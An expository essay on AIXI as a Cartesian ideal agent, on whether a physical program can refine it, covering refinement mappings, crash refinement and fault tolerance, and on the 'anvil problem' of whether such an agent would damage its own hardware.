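# Refining a Cartesian ideal agent into an implementation that can be modified or destroyed

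## What is a Cartesian ideal agent, and what would it mean for a program to refine it?

In AI theory, an ideal agent is a mathematical definition of perfect decision-making that ignores whether any machine could carry it out. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI chooses actions to maximize its expected reward in a world it does not know. Its definition places it outside that world, so it affects the world only through its actions and receives only observations and rewards in return. Such agents are called Cartesian, or dualistic, after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

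Any program that implements or approximates AIXI is part of the world it acts on. It depends on memory chips, a power supply and a cable to whatever it controls, and events in the world can alter, copy or destroy all of these. Refinement is computer science's exact account of when a program correctly implements a specification. It works well for clocks and queues, but whether it can work for AIXI depends on the details of how AIXI and refinement are defined.

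### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. The agent has no structure beyond its policy, so two policies that give the same action for every history are the same agent, whatever machinery produces the actions.

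Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the loop as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. In each cycle, the agent machine writes an action on one shared tape, and the environment machine reads it and writes a percept on a second shared tape for the agent machine to read. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The environment machine can therefore respond to anything the agent machine writes on the first shared tape, but it cannot read or change the agent machine's work tape or program.

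### The definition of AIXI

AIXI starts without knowing which environment it faces, so the definition begins with a hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the agent gives some prior probability. Write ν (the Greek letter nu) for one such environment, and

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

for the probability that it produces the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability of its own. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, set two conditions on ν. It must be chronological, so that no percept depends on later actions. It must also be lower semicomputable: some program can approximate the probability from below, getting ever closer, though nobody need know how large the remaining error is. They allow the probabilities of all next percepts to sum to less than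 one. One can read the missing amount, the semimeasure loss, as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they treat it as a technical device and rest nothing on that reading.

Call the class of all such environments M. AIXI mixes them:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ over ν in M of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here ξ (xi) is the mixture, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, which is the length in bits of the shortest program, on a fixed universal computer, that prints ν's number in a list of all the environments in M. An environment that takes 20 bits to specify starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. As percepts arrive, Bayes's rule shifts weight toward the environments that gave them higher probability.

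Next comes the value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h. With aₜ the action that π prescribes at h,

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ over eₜ of ν(eₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜ rₜ + Γₜ₊₁ · V(π, ν, h aₜ eₜ)]

The discount γₜ sets how much a reward at step t counts, and Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … is the total discount from step t onward, which must be finite. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. ν(eₜ | h aₜ) is the probability of the next percept given the history and the action. The value is the average, over every percept that might come next, of the immediate reward plus the value of continuing with the same policy.

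AIXI is a policy that has the highest possible value in the mixture ξ after every history. At history h it takes

the action a that maximises [max over π of V(π, ξ, h a)]

where V(π, ξ, h a) is the value if a comes next and π governs from then on. Two or more actions can tie, and the definition then leaves the choice open, so "AIXI" strictly names a family of policies.

As a toy example, suppose M contained only two environments. In the first, going left always gives a reward of 1 and going right always gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. If the first takes 3 bits to specify and the second takes 5, the first has four times the weight, so the agent goes left. If it then receives a reward of 0, the first environment's weight drops to zero because that environment gave the outcome zero probability, and the agent goes right from then on. AIXI does this with infinitely many environments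 and looks ahead through all their futures, so it may choose an action that gives little reward now because the action reveals which environment is the real one.

Some programs approximate the scheme. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports one that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

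### The assumptions inside the definition

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. The formulas contain at least five such assumptions, none stated as an axiom.

| Assumption | Where it sits in the definition | What can happen to a machine |
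|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | The same π appears on both sides of the value equation | Someone edits the program |
| Perfect memory | The policy takes the exact and complete history as its input | A record decays, or an intruder changes it |
| One agent | M contains no environment with another AIXI in it | A second copy runs in the next room |
| No interruption | The action that enters ν is always the one π prescribes | A cable breaks, or an operator overrides the output |
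| Unlimited computation | Finding the maximum takes no time and no energy | The answer comes late, and the processor needs power |

The one-agent assumption is the least obvious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if something in the environment is itself running AIXI, the environment is no longer lower semicomputable. It then falls outside the hypothesis class M, so the agent has no correct hypothesis to converge on. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the ideal policy maximises expected reward without accounting for the agent's own computation, although a real agent must do work to read observations, update beliefs and choose what to calculate. Hutter left computation out on purpose. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is, and Hutter offered AIXI as such a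 statement.

### Refinement

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system, a specification and a more detailed implementation. A trace is the sequence of externally visible events in one run. The implementation refines the specification if the specification allows every trace the implementation can produce. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) uses this condition to define "implements". The implementation need not produce every trace the specification allows, and may produce only one.

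Runs can be infinite, so checking them one by one is hopeless. Abadi and Lamport use a refinement mapping instead, a function f from states of the implementation to states of the specification that meets four conditions:

- f leaves the visible part of the state unchanged.
- f takes initial states to initial states.
- Every step of the implementation becomes, under f, either an allowed step of the specification or no step at all, which they call stuttering.
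- Complete runs satisfy any further demand the specification makes, typically that something eventually happens.

One can check the first three by looking at single states and single steps. If all four hold, trace inclusion follows.

For example, a counter's specification might have a hidden number n, which starts at 0 and can increase by one at a time up to 65,535, and a display, which also starts at 0 and can copy the current n at any moment. Its traces are sequences of displayed numbers that never decrease. The machine has only eight-bit words, each holding a number from 0 to 255, so it stores n in two of them, and the obvious mapping is n = 256 × high + low. To carry from 511 to 512, the machine must change (high, low) from (1, 255) to (2, 0), but it can write only one word at a time. If it clears the low word first, it passes through (1, 0), which maps to 256. A display that had just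 shown 511 and refreshes at that instant will show 256, producing a trace that the specification forbids.

The repair adds a one-bit carry flag, which the machine sets in the same instruction that clears the low word. The display and the next count must wait until the flag is clear. The new mapping is n = 256 × (high + carry) + low. Clearing the low word and setting the flag now takes n from 511 to 256 × (1 + 1) + 0 = 512, which is one legal count. Adding one to the high word and clearing the flag leaves n at 512, which is a stuttering step. Checking ordinary counts and display refreshes is easy and completes the proof.

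The specification so far doesn't require the counter to keep counting. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, illustrate this with a clock that shows only the hour. A specification that only lists the permitted steps also allows the clock to stop forever. They consider this a feature, because the requirement that the clock keep going can be added as a separate condition. A counter frozen by a power cut refines the bare specification but not the one with the added condition. The proof also covers only the steps in the description of the machine, and that description doesn't include a stray particle flipping a bit of the high word.

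Sometimes the traces match but no mapping exists, for instance because the implementation has discarded part of the past that the specification keeps. Abadi and Lamport prove that, under three technical conditions, one can always obtain a mapping by adding variables that record the past or predict the future without changing visible behaviour. This matters for AIXI because its policy takes the whole history as input, while any practical program would keep only a summary.

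### Three ways to match AIXI

For AIXI, the visible trace is the history of actions and percepts. The specification allows a history if every action in it was optimal when taken, whatever the percepts were. If several actions are tied for optimal, the program may choose any of them. The specification must also require that the program always outputs a next action, since otherwise a program that never outputs anything would count as a refinement.

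The strictest requirement is that the program take an AIXI action on every history. This is slightly stronger than trace inclusion, which covers only the histories that the program can reach through its own choices. The stricter requirement also covers histories in which the agent earlier took an action it would not have chosen. The difference has no effect on faultless hardware, because those histories never occur. They can occur once somebody can override the program's output, and trace inclusion doesn't guarantee that the program will then take an AIXI action.

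No program meets the strict demand of computing AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose some program did compute the policy. Then there would be a computable environment μ that runs a copy of that program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy predicts, and gives reward 1 forever after the first deviation. Because μ is computable, it belongs to M and has some positive weight w. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly, so as it keeps acting as predicted and receiving no reward, the value it computes for that policy approaches 0 and eventually falls below w. But the percepts so far fit μ perfectly, so μ has kept at least its original weight, and deviating would be worth at least w. The optimal value would then be lower than the value of an available policy, which is impossible.

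A weaker requirement is that the policy be ε-optimal, meaning that after every history its expected reward in the mixture is less than ε below the best possible. Trace inclusion cannot express this condition, because an expectation is a property of a whole probability distribution over traces. A program could be ε-optimal without ever taking the action AIXI would take. Because the expectation is an average over the mixture, such a program can also do badly in an environment whose current weight is below ε, and these may well include environments in which one particular cable is about to fail.

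The third option is to match AIXI in the limit. The program gives a provisional action after each second of computing and may revise it, but it is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right one. Leike and Hutter call a function with such an anytime algorithm limit computable, and they argue that an ideal that is not limit computable would be useless as a guide to practice. The guarantee is still weak, because nobody can tell in general when the answer has settled, and the agent may have to act before it does. The guarantee also assumes that the machine runs for as long as necessary with its memory intact, which is in doubt when the hardware can fail.

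Logicians sort problems into levels by how uncomputable they are. The first level contains computable problems. The second contains problems a computer can solve in the limit, or in finite time with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether any given program halts. The third requires a stronger oracle, one that answers the halting question for machines that already have the first. With the value function given above, Leike and Hutter place exact AIXI no higher than the third level and an ε-optimal version no higher than the second. For some universal computers, even the ε-optimal version is not computable. Under Hutter's older value function, which counts only rewards in histories that never end, an ε-optimal policy is not computable even in the limit for some universal computers. This corrected the 2003 exposition, which had called AIXI asymptotically computable.

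Another option is to replace the target with one that can be computed. Hutter constructed AIXItl, a variant of AIXI that outperforms, in a precise sense, every agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t units of time per cycle. AIXItl itself needs time of order t · 2^l per cycle, and 2^l exceeds 10³⁰ even when l is only 100.

### Uncomputable, and outside the world

AIXI has two separate defects as a target for implementation. No computer can calculate it, and it is not located anywhere in the world it acts on. Published accounts tend to derive the second defect from the first, but making AIXI computable would not by itself place it in the world. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, argue that AIXI cannot consider itself part of an environment because its incomputability puts its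 implementation outside the hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, likewise describe AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the environments it faces. They are right that no hypothesis in M contains AIXI.

Suppose AIXI runs on a device that has the strong oracle of the third level and calculates the exact policy instantly. The device sits in a steel box in a laboratory, a wire carries its actions to a robot arm, and a disk beside it stores the history. The box matches AIXI in the strictest sense, because it returns an optimal action for any history on the disk. If somebody cuts the wire, the box still returns optimal actions, but the arm doesn't move. If somebody rewrites part of the disk, the box returns an optimal action for a history that never happened. If somebody melts the box, it stops returning actions. None of these failures is due to uncomputability,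 because the oracle has removed it.

Whether cutting the wire breaks refinement depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the visible events are the symbols that leave the box, the cut does not break refinement, because an environment that ignores every action is a member of M and AIXI has a policy for it. If the visible events are the movements of the arm, refinement fails at the first movement that does not occur. The definition of AIXI does not settle the question, because it does not specify which physical event is an action. The question does not arise for the counter, since everyone agrees on what the display is.

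An agent can also be computable and still Cartesian. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture for any countable class of environments, and one instance is the agent with two left-or-right hypotheses, which a pocket calculator could run if the agent's lifetime were finite. This agent is just as Cartesian as AIXI, and neither of its hypotheses includes the calculator. Even if a third hypothesis described the calculator and its battery, the value formula would still take the agent's future actions from the policy, whatever the battery's state under that hypothesis. This feature is the starting point of the anvil problem, the objection that an agent that cannot represent damage to its own computation has no reason to avoid it. Enlarging the class with reflective oracles lets the hypotheses include agents as powerful as the agent itself, but Wyeth and Hutter note that the result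 is still computationally unbounded.

The opposite of a Cartesian agent is an embedded one, a physical part of the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself as something in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. An agent in her position has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and consists of the same kind of parts as everything around it. (The word can mislead. Hutter, in the 2012 survey, also speaks of an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, and there it means only that the two interact.)

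Being smaller than the world is mostly a limit on computation, and better algorithms can ease it. The missing channels and the ordinary parts cause different problems for refinement. Without channels there is no agreed list of visible events, so the condition that a mapping preserve the visible part of the state cannot be applied. With ordinary parts, things other than the agent's own program can change its memory, such as a magnet, a technician or another program. The proof for the counter worked because the machine's description left all of these out.

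## How do refinement proofs cope with machines that can fail?

As we saw with the counter, a refinement proof doesn't cover failures that its description of the machine leaves out. People who verify software therefore either publish their assumptions about the hardware, or add some of the failures to the description and prove refinement again.

### What verified systems assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification, on the assumption that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. On some processors, an automatic check of the compiled code has since removed the compiler from that list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors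 and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, nobody may tamper with it, and it must stay within its operating conditions. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must not overwrite the kernel. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

CompCert is a verified compiler for C. Its main theorem is that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the source program, and CompCert's manual presents this theorem as the specification of a correct compiler. As Besson, Blazy and Wilke explain, the theorem applies only if the source program has a defined meaning. C leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program avoids them. CompCert's memory model also lets a program allocate without limit,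 so the theorem doesn't cover a compiled program that runs out of real memory.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, writes that the seL4 team still tests, among other things, the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether the verified functions are the ones users wanted. He adds that the evidence so far suggests that bugs don't turn up in the verified code.

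### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. An algorithm is an abstract object, so a theorem about it can be certain. But a running program is part of a physical machine, and people learn how physical machines behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. A proof about the algorithm therefore can't establish with certainty what the computer will do. Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that one can deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

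Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had, and distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is never conclusive.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, traced much of the quarrel to a failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing modelled. He agreed with Fetzer that the theorems are about the model, but not that this makes them useless, since the same is true of all applied mathematics and engineers understand computers better than most of the things they model. A reader then pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by omitting "in any given environment" from a sentence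 about executing a program. Barwise replied that the phrase was ambiguous, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Fetzer was right that the theorems hold only if their assumptions about the physical system are true. This is a minor limitation for a kernel, because chip makers work hard to make the hardware behave as assumed. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, conceded that machines sometimes fail but thought that programmers would be much better off if that were the usual reason programs failed. The assumptions are harder to satisfy for a system that acts on its surroundings. Barwise thought that modelling the computer was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling its environment and its users, and that many so-called bugs come from situations nobody anticipated.

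McCarthy suggested writing two specifications for such systems. For a program that directs aircraft to land, the first would relate the program's inputs to its outputs, and could be checked by mathematics alone. The second would require that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on radios and sensors working and pilots following instructions. AIXI's definition is a specification of the first kind if the agent's actions are the symbols that leave the box, and is closer to the second kind if they are movements of the robot arm.

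### What a destroyed machine violates

If somebody melts the steel box after its thousandth action, then like the stopped clock, it will never give a wrong action. It therefore refines a specification that only limits which actions may appear, but violates one that also requires another action after every percept.

Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement safety and the second kind liveness. Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, give definitions that follow earlier work by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider:

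- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

Every specification of the kind they consider combines one of each. For AIXI, "every action is optimal" is safety and "another action always comes" is liveness. (Here "safety" has nothing to do with danger. A melted box is perfectly safe in this sense.)

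Nobody can therefore detect a liveness violation by watching for a finite time, since a silent box may be dead or still calculating. A deadline makes the failure detectable, because "an action comes within one second of each percept" is a safety property, which the melted box violates one second after the next percept. But AIXI's definition has numbered steps and no clock, so the implementer would have to supply the deadline.

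### Crash refinement

*Push-Button Verification of File Systems via Crash Refinement* (Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2016) took the second route and put crashes into the model. Its toolkit, Yggdrasil, automatically checks whether a file system keeps its data consistent when the power can fail at any moment. The paper describes each operation as a function f(s, x, b), where s is the state of the disk, x the input and b a crash schedule, a list of true-or-false values recording which steps took effect. A single write has two such values, and the disk changes only if both are true. The first is true if the write reached the disk's temporary cache, and the second if it went on from there to permanent storage.

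Let f₀ be an operation in the specification and f₁ the same operation in the implementation. Start both from equivalent, uncorrupted states and give them the same input. Then f₁ is a crash refinement of f₀ if

- without a crash, both end in equivalent, uncorrupted states, and
- for every crash schedule b₁ of the implementation, the specification has some schedule b₀ that leads to an equivalent, uncorrupted state.

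The second condition is like trace inclusion, with crashes allowed on both sides. Without the first condition, the second would admit a file system that ignores every write, because the specification could always match that behavior by crashing first.

Many systems also run recovery code when they restart. In that case the second condition applies to the state after recovery, and the recovery code must be idempotent, meaning that repeating it makes no difference:

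rec(s, no crash) = rec(rec(s, b), no crash), for every state s and crash schedule b

Here rec is the recovery code. If it crashes halfway and starts again, it must end where an uninterrupted recovery would have ended.

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues tried the method on a toy file system. The tool found two bugs that had not appeared in test runs. After the researchers fixed them, the tool proved the system correct in under 30 seconds, for operation sequences of any length and disks of up to 2⁶⁴ blocks.

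### A two-block write, interrupted and repaired

Suppose the toy agent with two left-or-right hypotheses stores only its latest step on disk, with the action in one block and the reward in another. It has gone left and received 0, so the disk holds (left, 0). It then goes right, receives 1, and must change the record to (right, 1). The specification treats this change as a single event that happens either completely or not at all if there is a crash.

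The real disk writes one block at a time. If the power fails between the two writes, the disk may hold (right, 0), a step that never took place. After restarting, the agent would infer from this record that going right gives no reward, and go left.

The usual repair is a write-ahead log. The program uses three extra blocks, two for a log and one for a flag. It works in four stages, and after each it waits until the disk has stored everything permanently:

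1. Write "right" and "1" to the log.
2. Set the flag.
3. Copy the log to the two main blocks.
4. Clear the flag.

On restart, the recovery code reads the flag. If the flag is set, the code carries out stages 3 and 4. If not, it does nothing.

| When the power fails | Main blocks | Flag | After recovery | Matching event in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disk stores the flag | (left, 0) | Clear | (left, 0) | A crash before the change |
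| After that, before any copying | (left, 0) | Set | (right, 1) | The change, then a crash |
| Halfway through copying | (right, 0) or (left, 1) | Set | (right, 1) | The change, then a crash |
| After the disk clears the flag | (right, 1) | Clear | (right, 1) | The change, then a crash |

If the power fails again during recovery, the flag is still set or the copying is already complete, so repeating the recovery gives the same result. The flag serves the same purpose as the carry flag in the counter. While it is set, the refinement mapping takes the record from the log and ignores the main blocks.

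The argument assumes that the disk never writes half a block, and it depends on the waits. Without the wait between stages 1 and 2, the disk could store the flag before the log, and recovery would copy garbage into the main blocks. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues removed a similar wait from their toy file system, and Yggdrasil produced the sequence of writes that would corrupt it.

For an agent, though, a correct disk isn't enough. In the first row of the table, the disk goes back to (left, 0), as its specification allows, even though the agent went right and received a reward. The history on the disk is now missing a step, and AIXI's policy takes the complete history as its input. The program could record each action before sending it, but if the power then fails, the recovery code can't tell from the disk whether the action was sent. It also can't undo a movement of the arm the way it can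 undo a half-finished write.

### Recovery in layers

Storage systems often stack several repairs of this kind. Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues (2019), in *Argosy*, verified a write-ahead log running on top of a pair of mirrored disks. A crash can leave the two disks with different contents, so the mirroring layer has its own recovery code, which copies missing writes across. If the power fails during the log's recovery, the disks may differ again, and the mirroring layer must recover again before the log can. In their model, an interrupted run therefore has the form

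a crashed operation, then any number of crashed recoveries, then one complete recovery

Under the criterion of recovery refinement, an operation interrupted by a crash must look to the layer above like either a plain crash or the whole operation followed by a crash. A crash between operations must look like a plain crash, uninterrupted operations must match the specification, and successful start-up must leave the system in a permitted state. A proof checked in the proof assistant Coq shows that two recovery refinements combine into one. An engineer can thus verify the log on the assumption that the mirrored disks behave as a single disk, verify the mirroring separately, and obtain a proof for the whole stack.

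The criteria from Chajed and colleagues and from Yggdrasil both assume that a run ends with one complete recovery. Chajed and colleagues use "crash" to mean that the whole system halts and needs a restart, and Yggdrasil's conditions describe the disk after a recovery finishes. A melted machine never completes a recovery, so neither criterion covers it.

Both groups also assume, without proof, that their description of a crash is accurate. Chajed and colleagues warn that if it omits something a real crash can do, their results may not hold for real systems. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues state their assumption as an axiom, that the physical disk is a crash refinement of their mathematical disk. This axiom expresses the gap Fetzer pointed to in one line that an engineer can test.

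### Faults as extra steps

Permanent failure needs a more general model. Arora and Kulkarni represent a fault as an extra step that changes the program's variables. A fault model is then a list F of such steps, and a run can mix program steps with steps from F. To represent destruction, one can add a variable called "working" that a fault sets to false, and allow the program to take a step only when "working" is true.

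They use two sets of states. The invariant S contains states from which the program meets its specification as long as no fault occurs. The fault-span T is a larger set that neither the program nor the faults can leave. A program can tolerate the faults in F in three ways:

- *Masking:* starting anywhere in T, it meets the whole specification despite the faults.
- *Fail-safe:* starting anywhere in T, it meets at least the safety part.
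- *Nonmasking:* it may violate the specification for a while, but from some point on it behaves correctly.

One example is a program that reads the value at a memory address, where a fault can remove both the address and its value from memory. If the program waits until the address is present before reading, it is fail-safe, meaning it may return no value but never returns a wrong one. If it reads without checking while another step fetches missing entries from elsewhere, it is nonmasking, meaning it may return a wrong value before the right one. A program that both checks and fetches can mask the fault.

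Arora and Kulkarni use "detector" for a component that checks and "corrector" for one that repairs. They proved that when a designer refines a fault-intolerant program into a fault-tolerant one in certain standard ways, the result contains detectors if it is fail-safe, correctors if it is nonmasking, and both if it is masking.

If the fault model includes melting, the steel box is fail-safe at best. Adding detectors and correctors inside the box doesn't help, because they melt too. A second box in another building could take over, and the pair would mask the loss of either one, but only if the fault model excludes the loss of both.

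Arora and Kulkarni also assume that only finitely many faults occur in any run. They note that without an assumption like this, it is generally impossible to guarantee that a program makes progress.

### From a disk to an agent

The first obstacle to using these methods for AIXI is that its definition doesn't include crashes. A crash refinement can end in any state that the specification could reach by crashing, and AIXI has no such states. Adding them would change the ideal. The alternative is the stricter criterion used in *Reducing Crash Recoverability to Reachability* (Koskinen and Yang, 2016), which requires every recovered run to match some run without a crash. For an agent, a crash would then have to look like a pause. Hutter's formal loop permits pauses of any length because the environment machine waits for the next action, but traffic keeps moving while a car's computer restarts.

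The fault model must also be complete. Yggdrasil's theorem holds only if the file system is the sole user of the disk, so somebody who edits the disk directly can invalidate it. The toolkit can generate a checker that detects any resulting inconsistency, but some edits leave the disk consistent. For example, if an intruder changes (right, 1) to (left, 1) while the flag is clear, the record becomes false but the checker finds nothing wrong. An agent that works among people and other programs is exposed to many more potential intruders than a disk in a locked server room, and Barwise's point about modelling the environment applies to each of them.

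The recovery code has to survive as well. Idempotence means it can be rerun safely after an interruption, but doesn't protect it from being altered. In Arora and Kulkarni's definitions, faults change only the program's variables, so its instructions always survive. An engineer can treat the instructions as data and have a smaller program check and restore them, but then that program has to survive. Adding layers shrinks the unprotected part but doesn't eliminate it.

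The agent's own actions may also cause faults. Crash refinement covers every possible crash schedule, so it doesn't matter whether a crash comes from bad luck, an enemy or the agent itself, as long as the model includes that kind of crash. The cause does matter for ε-optimality, which concerns average reward. An engineer who assumes a fixed failure rate of one in a million per hour will get the average wrong if the agent often drives its robot through water.

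The assumption that faults eventually stop can also fail when the agent's own actions cause the faults. Suppose that at some history the optimal action is to press a switch that cuts the box's power for one minute, before the box can record the step. When the power returns, the recovery code correctly restores the last complete record, which dates from before the press. The history is the same as before, so the optimal action may be the same too. If it is, the box presses the switch again, and the agent never gets past this step even though every recovery works correctly. An ordinary file system doesn't have this problem, because nothing it writes to the disk cuts off its own power.

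A program could escape the loop by leaving the switch alone, but it would no longer refine AIXI if pressing the switch is the only optimal action at that history. However well engineers protect the box, a faithful implementation will press the switch whenever doing so has the highest value in AIXI's calculation, so the box's survival depends on whether that calculation includes a penalty for losing power.

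## Would an AIXI-like agent destroy its own hardware?

The best-known argument that AIXI's calculation contains no such penalty began as a blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A reader had claimed that, given enough processor time, one could build a working AI out of AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that this common claim was false, partly because AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He said they couldn't conceive of an outside event changing the structure of their own computations. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* takes its name from this remark.

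### What the premises establish

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No hypothesis in M contains a computation of AIXI.
2. So no hypothesis in M describes an outside event that changes how AIXI computes its later actions.
3. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose optimally at every later step.
4. Therefore AIXI will at some point try the anvil.

The premises are true. The first holds because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in M, as Wyeth and Hutter note. AIXItl is computable, but it exceeds the limits on length and running time that it sets for the programs it considers. The second premise would hold even without the first, as the pocket calculator example showed, because a hypothesis supplies only percepts and the actions always come from the policy. The third describes the maximum over policies in AIXI's definition. *Anvil Problem*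 points out that this definition assumes the agent will take the maximizing action even after something has predictably destroyed its implementation.

Together they support the weak conclusion that AIXI cannot represent the anvil as damage to itself. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues for this point in a dialogue between Xia, who defends AIXI, and Rob, who presents Yudkowsky's views. Xia proposes attaching a scanner that feeds the states of AIXItl's transistors into its percepts, so that AIXItl can learn about its own hardware. Rob answers that AIXItl could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still treat all its future actions as the result of updating on its present memories, because its equation allows no alternative.

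The three premises are not enough to show the strong conclusion, that AIXI will drop the anvil. AIXI drops the anvil only if doing so has a higher expected reward than any other action, and none of the premises is about reward.

### Ruin, prize, or nothing much

The anvil can have a low value in an environment that doesn't contain AIXI. M includes computable environments in which, once the anvil lands, the camera image is black and the reward is 0 forever, whatever AIXI does. In such an environment AIXI gives the anvil a value of 0, as would an agent that perfectly understood its own hardware. A commenter under Bensinger's dialogue made a similar point, that in some hypotheses AIXI's actions have no effect after a certain moment.

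Suppose, to keep things simple, that AIXI's mixture contains three environments that differ only in what happens after the anvil lands. In "ruin", the reward is 0 forever. In "prize", it is 1 forever. In "nothing", life goes on as before, with value v. If AIXI never drops the anvil, it gets v in all three. Write w for the current weight of each environment. Then

value of dropping = w(prize) · 1 + w(nothing) · v + w(ruin) · 0

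and, since the weights sum to one,

value of dropping − value of not dropping = w(prize) · (1 − v) − w(ruin) · v

The weight of "nothing" cancels out. An agent that is doing well, with v = 0.9, will drop the anvil only if "prize" has more than nine times the weight of "ruin". If v is 0.1, it will drop the anvil if "prize" has more than a ninth of the weight of "ruin". So the strong conclusion also requires the premise that, at some point in AIXI's life, environments that reward dropping the anvil have enough weight relative to those that punish it.

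Experience can't settle this directly, because the three environments produce the same percepts until the anvil lands. Bayes's rule therefore keeps the ratios between their weights the same as in the prior, so the dispute is about the prior, which depends on program length.

Rob argues that "ruin" needs a long program. Xia suggests adding a special DEATH symbol, and deleting every hypothesis in which anything else follows it, or simply allowing hypotheses that halt. Rob replies that a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then switches to endless DEATH is always longer than some program that reproduces the same percepts and carries on as usual. He compares it to a morning on which the toaster keeps burning you in implausible ways. You would not conclude that making toast might end the universe. (The mixture in fact already allows percepts to stop, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter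 (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.)

Another commenter had the opposite intuition about program length. An agent that has learned how cameras and cables work already has a hypothesis that predicts a black image when something crushes its camera. A program that predicted a clear view of the laboratory instead would need a special exception for that camera. Someone else objected that every hypothesis AIXI considers must single out the camera anyway, since its percepts come from there. Neither side calculated the program lengths. The physical argument seems better for the camera image, but it is less clear that it works for reward, because AIXI has never experienced a reward channel that stayed at zero.

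Even if Rob is right about the lengths, his argument shows only that "nothing" outweighs "ruin", and the weight of "nothing" makes no difference to the choice. If "prize" is just as improbable as "ruin", AIXI is close to indifferent, which is dangerous in a different way. Let "nothing" have weight 0.99, "ruin" 0.01 and "prize" 0, with v = 0.5. AIXI then expects to lose 0.005 by dropping the anvil. If dropping it raised v by a little over one percent in the "nothing" environment, AIXI would drop it. In Rob's example of such a benefit, AIXI has noticed that its camera lens gets gritty and might smash the camera to see better. The main danger with such an agent is carelessness about its hardware, more than curiosity about anvils. It might well go over a cliff to shorten its route.

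### Would AIXI be curious enough?

Yudkowsky's "just to see what happens" suggests that exploration could also lead to the strong conclusion. Some agents do explore enough to destroy themselves. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In every computable environment, with probability 1, the value such an agent achieves approaches the best value still available from its current situation. They proved that if the true environment offers no way of getting near-maximal reward forever, every possible event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer reach anything dangerous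 would have lost many of its abilities.

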